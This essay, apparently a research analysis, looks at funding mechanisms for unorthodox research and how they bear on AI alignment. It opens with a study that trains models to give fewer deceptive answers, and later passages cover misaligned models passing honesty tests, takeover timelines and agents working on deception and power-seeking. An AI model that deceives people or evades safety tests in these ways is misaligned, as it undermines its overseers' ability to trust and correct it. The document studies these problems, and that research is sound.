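To test this, they told models to imagine owning an expensive object and a cheap one, kept in different rooms. Bob wants to steal the expensive object and asks the model which room to go to. They counted an answer as deceptive if the model sent Bob to the room with the cheap object.

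| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The training had little effect on the models' general abilities.

These changes are large, but it is unclear whether the models became more honest. A model that had begun to confuse itself with Bob might name the room where it would look for the expensive object. AE Studio checked for this with a question about what different people know, and the models still told the perspectives apart. This rules out total confusion, but the models might still confuse the perspectives in scenarios like the training prompts. The burglar scenario is also an odd measure of alignment, because most people would want an assistant to mislead a burglar.

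Critics on LessWrong worried about side effects. One asked whether greater overlap would improve a model's social abilities, and so perhaps its ability to manipulate people. An AE Studio researcher expected little such effect, since a model can learn to predict people without overlap training, but wasn't certain, and acknowledged that people neglect some approaches for good reason. A critic also warned that if AE Studio trained AI on signals from human brains, another of its ideas, the AI might learn to manipulate those signals instead of doing what the person wants. AE Studio took the danger seriously, but replied that any contribution it made to AI capabilities would be small compared with what the rest of the industry was already doing. That is true of an idea that stays obscure, but less reassuring for a method meant to be useful enough for every company to adopt.

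AE Studio earns money from software and doesn't need a grant committee's approval to try an unusual idea, so "suppressed" doesn't describe its work. It is also too early to call the work correct, because anyone who tests many unlikely ideas will find some that look good by chance. Suppose the company tests 20 ideas, of which one is correct, and that a first experiment succeeds for 80% of correct ideas and 5% of wrong ones. On average, it will get 0.8 successes from the correct idea and 0.95 from the other 19, so a success is slightly more likely to come from a wrong idea than from the correct one. If a second, independent experiment with the same error rates also succeeds, the chance that the idea is correct rises from 46% to 93%. For self-other overlap, another group should run the second experiment, using a situation in which the model has something to gain by deceiving its own user.

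## Funding rules meant to protect unpopular work, and their results

Some funders have stopped ranking proposals purely by the average of the reviewers' scores because they think averaging screens out good ideas that few reviewers like. Some let one person overrule the panel, while others draw lots, support scientists for longer, or pay once the results are in. Very few have checked whether the new rule finds better work than the old one.

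### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has used one since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme and calls it a decisive vote. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), applicants submit an anonymous proposal, and three of the 21 panel members rate it independently for originality, impact and appropriateness. Each reviewer can give a decisive vote to one application. The foundation then screens the applicants' CVs and tries to fund every application that received a decisive vote. On its review form, Villum Fonden (2022) asks reviewers to save the vote for a "truly extraordinary" application and requires a written comment with it. Reviewers also assess how unlikely the idea is to suit a conventional programme, and a poor fit counts in the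 proposal's favour.

Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment 2025* (2025) explains that panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first look unripe, too risky or even naive. The vote helps only if a lone supporter knows something that the average doesn't reflect, and if the proposal reaches such a person. If 5% of potential reviewers would champion an agenda, a proposal with three reviewers has a 14% chance of meeting at least one of them. If all 21 panel members read it, the chance rises to 66%, but each member would then have to choose among many more proposals when casting a single vote.

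Nobody has published a comparison of how projects with a decisive vote turned out. Aarhus University describes interviews with 24 recipients of Villum Experiment grants about how the grant conditions affected their work. These interviews can show whether the recipients felt free to take risks, but not whether the decisive votes went to better ideas.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) may produce better evidence. Its 2027 budget request proposes trials of golden tickets, which a 2026 White House report also recommended. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*, from an association of social science organisations, says NSF's technology directorate is already piloting them. NSF has promised that a new Office of Metascience will assess such initiatives, expand those that work and end those that don't. Some scientists distrust the broader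 policy. Physics World's *Critics deride US administration’s ‘golden age of science’ report* quotes one objection that the government can't credibly claim to support "gold standard science" without peer review. A ticket used by a reviewer within a panel departs from peer review much less than that objection suggests, but it does let one person spend public money against the advice of the others.

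### Lone enthusiasm among rejected papers

ICLR, the machine-learning conference, publishes each reviewer's score for the papers it rejects as well as those it accepts. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used these scores to ask which rejected papers different rules would have rescued, and how often other researchers went on to cite them. The study covers 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020, when the conference used an unusual scoring scale. Each rule received the same number of extra places, at most 10% of the number of papers that ICLR had accepted that year. The rules were:

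- Panel mean: take the rejected papers with the highest average scores.
- Highest score: take those with the most favourable single review.
- Score variance: take those whose reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
- Lone enthusiasm: take those with the biggest gap between the best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers.

Wang then compared each set of rescued papers with what a lottery among all the rejected papers would have produced. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile, its rank among that year's submissions after two years. With 10% extra places, the results were:

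| Rule | Percentile points above a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Score variance | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone enthusiasm | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Selecting by the panel's mean score beat selecting by a single reviewer's enthusiasm by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09), and the latter did no better than a lottery. In a separate test with a similar result, Wang paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. Only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the conference's usual bar. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the difference was only 0.2 points.

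A funder with money for a few more projects would therefore do better, on this measure, to fund the runners-up. But lone enthusiasm is a harsh test of golden tickets because it removes the influence of the average, so it can select a paper that everyone thought poor and one reviewer thought slightly less poor. A real reviewer would probably use a ticket on a personal favourite. The highest-score rule is closer to that, and it did nearly as well as the panel mean. However, it seems to have done well because papers with one very high score tend to have good averages too, and its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. Real tickets might therefore go to decent proposals without adding anything to what the average already shows.

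Reviewers might also know things that their scores don't express, and having only one ticket might make them choose carefully. The study can't test this. ICLR gives reviewers a new alias for every paper, so Wang couldn't work out which paper each reviewer would have chosen.

The outcome is also an average, whereas funders adopt golden tickets in the hope of rare breakthroughs. Suppose that backing papers with one enthusiastic reviewer yielded one breakthrough in every hundred. Moving that paper from the 50th percentile to the 100th would raise the group's average by only half a percentile point, which is too small for this study to detect. The panel's mean score may not identify breakthroughs either, since ICLR's scores didn't track later disruption. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* suggests that this is because the conference selects for rigour, immediate contribution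 and fit, which are partly separate from long-term influence.

Wang had no citation record for 30% of the rejected papers. Under three assumptions about those papers, selecting by the panel mean still beat a lottery by 5 to 10 points, and selecting by a lone supporter's enthusiasm still didn't beat one. The assumptions don't cover the worst case, in which the missing papers are the ones the lone supporter was right about. That case can't be ruled out, because authors may be more likely to abandon an unfashionable paper after a rejection.

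The evidence is good enough that a funder who wants golden tickets should have to show that they work better than simply funding more runners-up. Azoulay has proposed that NIH test a milder alternative, quadratic voting, on randomly chosen panels. Casting *n* votes for a proposal uses *n*² of a reviewer's points, so a reviewer with 100 points could give ten votes to one proposal or five votes to each of four. Reviewers can give more weight to a proposal they feel strongly about, but each extra vote for it uses more points than the last, and their votes don't guarantee it a grant.

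### How much of a ranking is noise

Lotteries address a different problem, which is that a different set of reviewers would often have made different choices among proposals near the funding line, even though reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a hopeless one. Wang cites an Australian study by Graves and colleagues, who repeatedly resampled the reviewers' scores for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won grants, 59% would have lost in some of the samples. Only 9% of all the applications won in every sample. In an earlier study by Mayo and colleagues, even the top-ranked proposal would have missed out on a grant in 9% to 35% of cases because of which two reviewers happened to read it.

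If rankings near the funding cutoff are mostly noise, proposals just below it should do about as well as those just above. Stimulus money once let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that its usual cutoff would have excluded. Danthi and colleagues, whom Wang also cites, reported that these grants produced about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants that met the cutoff. The comparison was too imprecise to show that the two groups were equally good.

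Reviewers agree much more across the full range of proposals than within the middle group. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.85 for research projects in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, where the panels scored every proposal, but only 0.31 to 0.50 for fellowship applications that had already been sorted into a middle group. A lottery among all applicants would therefore waste a lot of information, and most funders that use a lottery draw only from part of the ranking.

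### Who enters the draw

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrow band. Heyard and colleagues, several of whom worked there, proposed a statistical method for finding it. Their model estimates each proposal's true quality θ from its scores, correcting for reviewers who are generally strict or generous. It then calculates an expected rank for proposal *i* by adding up the chances that each of the others is at least as good:

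*ER*ᵢ = 1 + Σ Pr(θᵢ ≤ θₖ)

Suppose the foundation can fund two of three proposals. The first has a 90% chance of being better than the second and a 95% chance of being better than the third, while the second has only a 55% chance of being better than the third. Their expected ranks are 1.15, 2.35 and 2.50. The first proposal clearly deserves a grant, but the reviewers have barely separated the other two, so the foundation could draw lots between them. In general, a proposal enters the draw if the uncertainty range around its rank overlaps the funding line.

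When Heyard and colleagues applied this to 79 fellowship applications that panels had discussed in February 2020, three of the five panels needed no lottery. In each of the other two, medicine and science and engineering, four applications would have competed for two places. The draw was small partly because they chose a 50% interval, which they call a political choice made because lotteries are controversial. A proposal that reviewers marked down heavily would never reach the lottery.

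Other funders hold a lottery among all applications above a quality threshold. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for one of its schemes. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began in 2022 with its Small Research Grants. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), its Fellows check whether each application is good enough, about 60% pass, and a lottery decides which of these get money.

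A draw with a low threshold protects unpopular proposals less than one might expect. The funder in the earlier example, who can pay for 10% of proposals, could fund the top 10% by score, or put the top 30% in a draw and fund a third of them. The table gives the chance of a grant for a proposal that is one standard deviation better than average.

| Reviewers' penalty | Fund the top 10% | Draw from the top 30% |
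|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 5% |

With a half-point penalty, the proposal does better under the ordinary ranking than in the lottery, where it also has to be drawn. In this model, the lottery helps only when the penalty is larger than the proposal's merit, so that reviewers rate it below average. Even then the lottery gives only a slight advantage, and it helps bad proposals with the same scores just as much.

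The main objection to drawing lots among all proposals that score above a threshold is that a proposal can lose to one that is clearly worse, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Limiting the lottery to a narrow band of scores avoids much of this, but tiny differences in score can then decide the outcome. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a result that under some existing designs, an arbitrarily small change to one review can turn a guaranteed grant into an equal draw among all the applicants. The paper proposes lotteries in which the odds change smoothly with the scores.

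### Lotteries change who applies

After the British Academy began awarding small grants partly by lottery, the number of applicants rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. AI might explain some of this rise, because it lets researchers write proposals faster. *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that applications to 12 funders worldwide grew by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. To account for such other causes, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the small grants with two of the academy's fellowship schemes. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. The comparison is convincing unless AI made applying easier for small grants more than for fellowships, which it may have done.

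Applicants also became more diverse. The share of Asian or Asian British applicants rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes a similar finding at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, whose Experiment! programme funded 183 risky projects between 2013 and 2021. Researchers who monitored its lottery concluded that it brought in a more varied group of grantees. Whether the ideas also became more varied is unknown, because nobody has compared the content of proposals before and after. A scientist who would never submit a heterodox proposal to a panel might try a lottery, because the reviewers only have to find it acceptable. If the number of grants stays the same, however, going from 600 to 1,100 applicants cuts the average chance of winning by 45%.

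Another design holds the lottery first, and reviewers then judge only the proposals drawn. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that this costs 68% less than ordinary review, and reports 23% more funded projects from women than under the previous procedure. This design saves time for reviewers and for applicants who lose the draw, but an unorthodox proposal that is drawn still has to persuade the same sceptical panel.

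Because a lottery awards grants by chance, a funder can measure the effect of funding by comparing winners with losers, as in a medical trial. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) did this with 88 applicants in New Zealand, followed for just under four years on average. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations, but the sample was so small that the result for papers is consistent with anything from a 33% drop to a 39% increase. A larger scheme could use the same method to find out whether unusual projects are worth funding.

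### Programme directors who overrule reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, asks outside experts to review proposals but leaves the choice largely to a programme director. Directors are technical experts who serve for only three years, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices. Each designs a programme around a technical target, such as a cheaper battery for electric cars, and invites proposals. After reading the reviews and the applicants' replies, the director recommends what to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees.

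Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which directors selected 31%. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number strictly by average score. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded under that rule. Reviews still influenced directors, and an extra point of average score on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. Directors also favoured proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, even when another reviewer gave a very low score. At equal average scores, a proposal that reviewers called "creative" was more likely to be funded.

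An ordinary panel would find some of this hard to copy. Directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted several different approaches to the same target. The battery programme funded nine of its 74 proposals, including new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. A director can tell which proposal would add an approach the others lack, but a reviewer who sees only a few of them can't. The director may then fund that approach despite thinking it less likely to work than the favourite, as Kitcher's model recommends.

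The projects that directors funded despite low average scores did about as well as the others in the short term. After adjustments, they were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, 2.6 points more likely to produce a patent application, and 3.1 points more likely to attract investors, customers or other commercial interest. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the estimates are so rough that, for patents, the data are consistent with a real gap of 20 points in either direction. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application, which suggests that some of the objections were sound.

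This is fairly good evidence that a competent person can depart from the panel's ranking without obvious harm. It doesn't show that the departures improved anything. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't see what would have become of the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over, and the longest-running projects had begun only about six years earlier. The rescued projects weren't typical low scorers either, because a director had seen something in each of them. (Kearney also invests with a firm that supports some companies funded by ARPA-E.)

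Giving staff discretion also helps only if they are willing to use it. From 1990 to 2006, NSF staff could make small exploratory grants without peer review. The Good Science Project, which campaigns to reform science funding, uses this programme to argue that staff who regard peer review as part of good science may hesitate to bypass it. A funder that gives its staff discretion may need to tell them that it expects some failures.

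### Supporting scientists for longer

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on earlier work but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. Capecchi got the grant and spent nearly all of it on the third project anyway. When the grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) tell this story in *NIH Peer Review* and ask how many scientists would have taken the same risk, since Capecchi would have lost the grant if the project had failed within the four years.

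The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, tries to make such gambles safer. It chooses scientists instead of projects, supports them for five years, usually renews that support at least once, and lets them change direction. At the time of the comparison below, the standard NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a defined project, and was hard to renew after a failure.

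*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who worked in the same subfields and had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. It gave more weight to the NIH-funded scientists who most resembled the HHMI group. In the version published in 2011, HHMI investigators produced 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment.

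After their appointment, HHMI's scientists used newer keywords, changed topic more, and were cited by a wider range of journals. These changes are better evidence of exploration than the flops, which the researchers take as a sign that the scientists took more risks and weren't simply rising stars whom the institute had spotted. If the scientists published 39% more papers in total and 35% more flops, flops made up about the same share of their work as before, as they would for a rising star who published more of everything.

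The timing also suggests that the funding had an effect. Both groups had similar trends in highly cited papers before the appointments and for three years afterwards, and the HHMI group pulled ahead only after four or five years. An evaluation at the end of an ordinary three-year grant would have found no benefit. Still, HHMI didn't appoint people at random, and an appointment brings money and prestige as well as time, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the longer horizon. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that the results would hold for less exceptional scientists. Unpopular agendas may miss out too, because a funder has to recognise somebody as exceptional before protecting their ideas, and someone known only for a heterodox idea might not qualify.

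NIH has copied parts of this design. Its Pioneer Awards back about 15 bold scientists a year but can't be renewed, so the winners soon have to compete for ordinary grants. Its MERIT awards extend existing grants, but only for people whose applications score near the very top, who may need protection least. Azoulay, who says nobody has rigorously evaluated the MERIT awards, suggests choosing some new grantees at random, telling them at the start that their grants will last between one and five years longer, and seeing whether they take more risks. This test would be expensive but easy to run, and it would separate the effect of longer funding from the effect of picking the best people.

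### The S-process and regranting

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives weight to individual enthusiasm from the start. Its S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes, works roughly like this:

1. The fund appoints several recommenders, who read the applications and declare conflicts of interest.
2. For each application, every recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly the value of further money falls.
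3. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their estimates.
4. Each funder makes similar estimates for the recommenders, to express how much money they would trust to each one's judgement.
5. Software uses these figures to simulate how the money would be spent if the funders delegated it to the recommenders.
6. The funders look at the result and can depart from it.

A small example shows why this differs from averaging. Two recommenders each have $100,000 to direct, and they value a grant of that size as follows:

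| Grant | Recommender A | Recommender B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 to project X | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Next $100,000 to project X | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| First $100,000 to project Y | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| First $100,000 to project Z | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Suppose recommenders A and B are evaluating projects X, Y and Z. If the projects are ranked by average score, X and Y get the money. If each recommender directs their own share, A funds X and B funds Z, even though A thinks Z is worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this second result. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone would be willing to fund.

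Regranting goes further, because regrantors have their own budgets and can fund work without waiting for a round or a discussion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also regrants through its Speculators, whose programme had a budget of $16 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Regrantors' opinions stay more independent because they don't have to hear the sceptics first, but they may also miss a good objection.

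Neither method has a published comparison with an ordinary panel, and a few advertised successes such as Timaeus can't give a success rate.

Letting a single recommender approve a grant can fund many more wrong proposals than correct ones. Suppose ten recommenders judge 200 unpopular proposals, of which ten are correct. Each recommender independently has a 15% chance of championing a correct proposal and a 5% chance of championing a wrong one. If one champion is enough, about 8 correct proposals and 76 wrong ones get money. Requiring two champions would fund about 5 correct proposals and 16 wrong ones, or three fewer correct proposals and 60 fewer wrong ones. A majority vote would fund almost none of either. A funder could therefore require one champion for a small grant and two for a large one. The results get worse if the recommenders' opinions aren't independent.

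### Paying after the results

Prizes and retrospective funding reward completed work, so reviewers don't have to judge a plan's prospects. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, disagreement about those prospects counts against unorthodox proposals. Funders set a prize's goal in advance, whereas retrospective funding rewards work that turned out to be valuable, even if nobody had asked for it.

Britain's longitude prize shows how a prize can help an outsider. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, and many experts expected the answer to come from astronomy. John Harrison, a carpenter by training, built an accurate sea clock instead. A voyage could test the clock whatever astronomers thought of it, but the prize's board disputed the results, and Harrison did not receive the last large payment from Parliament until 1773. He also needed advances from the board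 to keep working for decades, so the prize alone would not have been enough.

Investors can supply the early money if they expect a funder to pay later. Suppose a project costs $50,000 and a funder would pay $500,000 for a success. An investor who gives it a 15% chance expects to receive $75,000 and should fund it, while one who gives it 5% expects $25,000 and should not. The agenda then needs only one investor who believes in it, and that person bears the loss if it is wrong. Scene Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* reproduces such a plan from the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's grant programme would offer rejected projects on an "impact market", where people could buy shares whose value depended on how the project did. For legal reasons, any profits would go to charity. The plan named five potential buyers, all funders from the same broad community as the programme, so a project whose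 results that community refused to accept would have had no buyer.

Investors also lose no more money when a project does harm than when it simply fails. A project with a 15% chance of a large benefit and a 15% chance of an equally large harm has no net benefit to society on average, but it looks as profitable to an investor as a project with the same chance of benefit and no risk of harm. A retrospective funder would have to refuse to reward projects that were dangerous when they began, even if they ended well, so it would still have to judge plans.

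Ordinary grants already work partly like prizes. Azoulay and colleagues describe how NIH applicants often finish two of a proposal's three aims before applying, then use the new grant to start work for their next proposal. This suits established laboratories, which have money left over from earlier grants. A newcomer with an unpopular idea has no such money, and paying everyone only after they produce results would make this worse unless someone also made small early grants.

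### The rules side by side

The evidence for these rules is uneven, and none of the studies measured whether a rule helped agendas that most of a field thought mistaken.

| Rule | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden ticket | The panel outvotes one well-informed supporter | Weak and mostly unfavourable: no gain in average citations at ICLR, and no comparison using real tickets | One reviewer can fund a mistake |
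| Partial lottery | Small differences in scores decide who wins near the funding line | Strong that such differences are noisy, fair that more people apply, none on unpopular ideas | Better proposals lose to worse ones |
| Programme director's discretion | The panel prefers work that nobody dislikes and ignores the mix of approaches | Moderate: no clear short-term loss at one agency | One person's taste decides |
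| Longer support for scientists | An early failure ends a risky programme | Moderate: many more hits at HHMI, but no random assignment | Money goes to people who are already successful |
| S-process and regranting | Several sceptics block a project that one person would fund | Weak: arithmetic and single cases | Any enthusiast can fund a wrong idea |
| Prizes and retrospective funding | Reviewers underrate a plan because they expect it to fail | Weak: mostly theory | Somebody else must pay first, and investors ignore possible harm |

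## How much of this applies to alignment, and what a portfolio would look like

Funders have tried most of these rules in biology, medicine or engineering, and researchers have judged the results mainly by citations and patents. Alignment differs from those fields in five ways that matter here. Success is harder to observe, there may be less time, fewer people decide what gets funded, some projects could do harm, and AI systems now do part of the research.

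### No safe final test

A drug company can find out whether a drug works by running a trial. The equivalent for alignment would be to put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are systematically bad at this kind of judgement, and that choices between research directions are similarly hard to check. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and special relativity led the field to give up the idea. Alignment researchers might discover an equally confident mistake only after someone had deployed a misaligned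 system.

This makes alignment a low-power field in Akerlof and Michaillat's sense, but mainly where agendas compete. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much empirical alignment work looks like normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating, and that conceptual work is harder to evaluate. Mathematicians can check a proof, but they can't as easily check whether its assumptions hold for real AI systems. So reviewers may be able to tell good work from bad within an agenda, but they often can't judge between agendas, because proponents of different agendas disagree about which proxies are informative. For example, someone who expects deceptive models to pass honesty tests learns little when a model passes one.

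Bowkis and colleagues also warn that several pieces of evidence can all be wrong together if they share an assumption. Suppose three safety tests each independently miss 10% of misaligned systems, unless an assumption they share is false, in which case they miss all of them. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, a misaligned system has a 5.1% chance of passing all three tests. Adding a fourth test of the same kind lowers this only to 5.0%, whereas adding a test that misses half of misaligned systems but doesn't need the assumption lowers it to about 2.5%. An unfashionable agenda can therefore be worth funding for the independent evidence it provides, even if its methods are weaker than the favoured ones.

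### Agendas that need decades

Neural networks took 25 years to go from Hinton's fellowship to the ImageNet result. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI becomes too powerful for further alignment research to matter, an agenda that needs five years has a 59% chance of finishing in time, and one that needs 25 years has a 7% chance. If the yearly chance is 25%, those chances fall to 24% and less than 0.1%.

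Nobody knows how likely powerful AI is to arrive in any given year. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a wide range of dates as plausible, and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach they could put in place if powerful AI came soon. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that researchers and funders should hedge differently. People who can do research immediately may have the most influence on the risk of an AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by about 2027. Money may matter more if that happens closer to 2035, because there would be time to train people and start organisations. If Forethought is right, a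 funder has more reason than an individual researcher to support slower agendas.

A slow agenda might also be useful unfinished. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people could hand a half-developed theory to capable AI researchers, who would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. Commenters on LessWrong raised several problems:

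- Nikola Jurkovic thought that AI companies would probably not assign their agents to an agenda that their leaders don't respect.
- John Wentworth replied that outsiders could use publicly available models instead, which works only while companies sell access to models near the frontier. Lucas Teixeira added that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own projects.
- Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by about a factor of ten, and worried that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas.

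A tenfold cut is severe, but for a 25-year agenda it is smaller than the cut implied by the calculation above, which assumes that unfinished work is worth nothing. Funders could therefore spend some money on clear write-ups of unpopular agendas, including their open problems and failed attempts, so that others can continue them.

### Few people decide

NIH has many review committees, so one committee's prejudice affects only part of biomedicine. An earlier 2026 edition of Manifund's funder bulletin counted about 110 people working on AI safety grants at the main funders, about 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. If those 70 share a blind spot, it affects most of the funding. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues for bringing in other donors.

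Hazell, who worked on AI governance grants at Coefficient, regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because there weren't enough staff to evaluate them. Unfamiliar agendas probably suffer more from this because they take longer to evaluate.

Even a funder that looks for neglected ideas starts with what its staff know. The Alignment Project deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It also acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about scalable oversight because its teams and collaborators had worked on that, and it invited proposals outside its list. But a small group can change its rules quickly, and persuading a few funders to try something new should be much easier than reforming NIH.

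### Agendas that could do harm

A failed biology project usually just wastes money, but an alignment project can do worse if it makes AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to control them. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful and so easier to sell. Popular agendas carry this risk too, and may do more damage because more people work on them.

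Letting one enthusiast approve a grant can be risky when the project could cause harm. Suppose a dangerous project applies to ten grantmakers, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any one of them can fund it, there is a 65% chance that somebody will, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If two have to agree, the chance falls to 26%. A funder could let one person overrule the panel about whether an idea is promising, but still require a second person to agree that it is safe to try.

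### AI systems that test ideas

AI agents have made some first tests much cheaper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They also succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, which suggests that experts do reject workable ideas and that cheap tests can catch some of these mistakes.

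*Takes on automating alignment* objects that people might have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. When Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's production training system to test one of the best methods, the method brought no clear improvement. A good result in a cheap first test can therefore justify a second test, but not much more.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared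 with $150 for a person.

Cheap research isn't necessarily varied, though. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the agents' methods on sycophancy followed the same published approach. Wen's agents also crowded into a few directions unless the researchers assigned them different ones, and the agents given different directions got better results faster. But Chen and colleagues found no relation between how widely their agents explored and how well they did. In two extra runs, Chen's team accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. In a broader audit of the models' behaviour, the resulting method did much better than usual on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

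Chen and colleagues also found that starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. But on the two topics where they measured novelty, the human ideas scored about the same as the agents' own (36 out of 100 compared with 39 for sycophancy, and 41 compared with 42 for power-seeking). We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how the agents would do with a heterodox idea, though this would be easy to test at these prices.

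David Demitri Africa argues that as experiments become cheaper, money should go to senior researchers with good judgement about what to study. Wen and colleagues ask whether the field needs good taste at all, or just diversity. Where an experiment can settle the matter, diversity looks like the better choice, since a funder can try many ideas and keep those that work. Where no experiment can settle it, someone has to use judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is least reliable in these cases. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment may have few tasks with safe experimental feedback. An agenda that doesn't produce a measurable score will benefit less from cheap AI labour, so it will look expensive beside one that does.

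### The case for hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that philanthropy may be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good, on average, as one that is certain to prevent 500. Karnofsky was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and gave three reasons to expect such bets to be good ones:

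- Philanthropists had done it before. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.
- Foundations don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can support ideas that companies and governments can't.
- Venture capitalists, who face a similar problem, also make most of their money from a few investments.

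Karnofsky therefore argued that a funder shouldn't demand strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or make decisions by compromise among many people. In his ideal grant, a trusted specialist is excited about somebody whose approach few others appreciate. He would still take it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with the funder.

Karnofsky raised most of the obvious objections. The famous successes could be survivors among many forgotten failures. Karnofsky replied that the donors in these examples were among the most prominent in their fields, so they hadn't been picked from a huge number of donors. That answers the objection for donors but not for individual grants, because each donor may have made many. Other funders may also have had good reason to turn down the projects that nobody else supports. And a funder that relies on trusted friends can end up in an echo chamber. Karnofsky,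 who lived with friends interested in the same causes, proposed disclosing such relationships and looking hard for opposing arguments, but thought that funders would lose too much by excluding friends' ideas.

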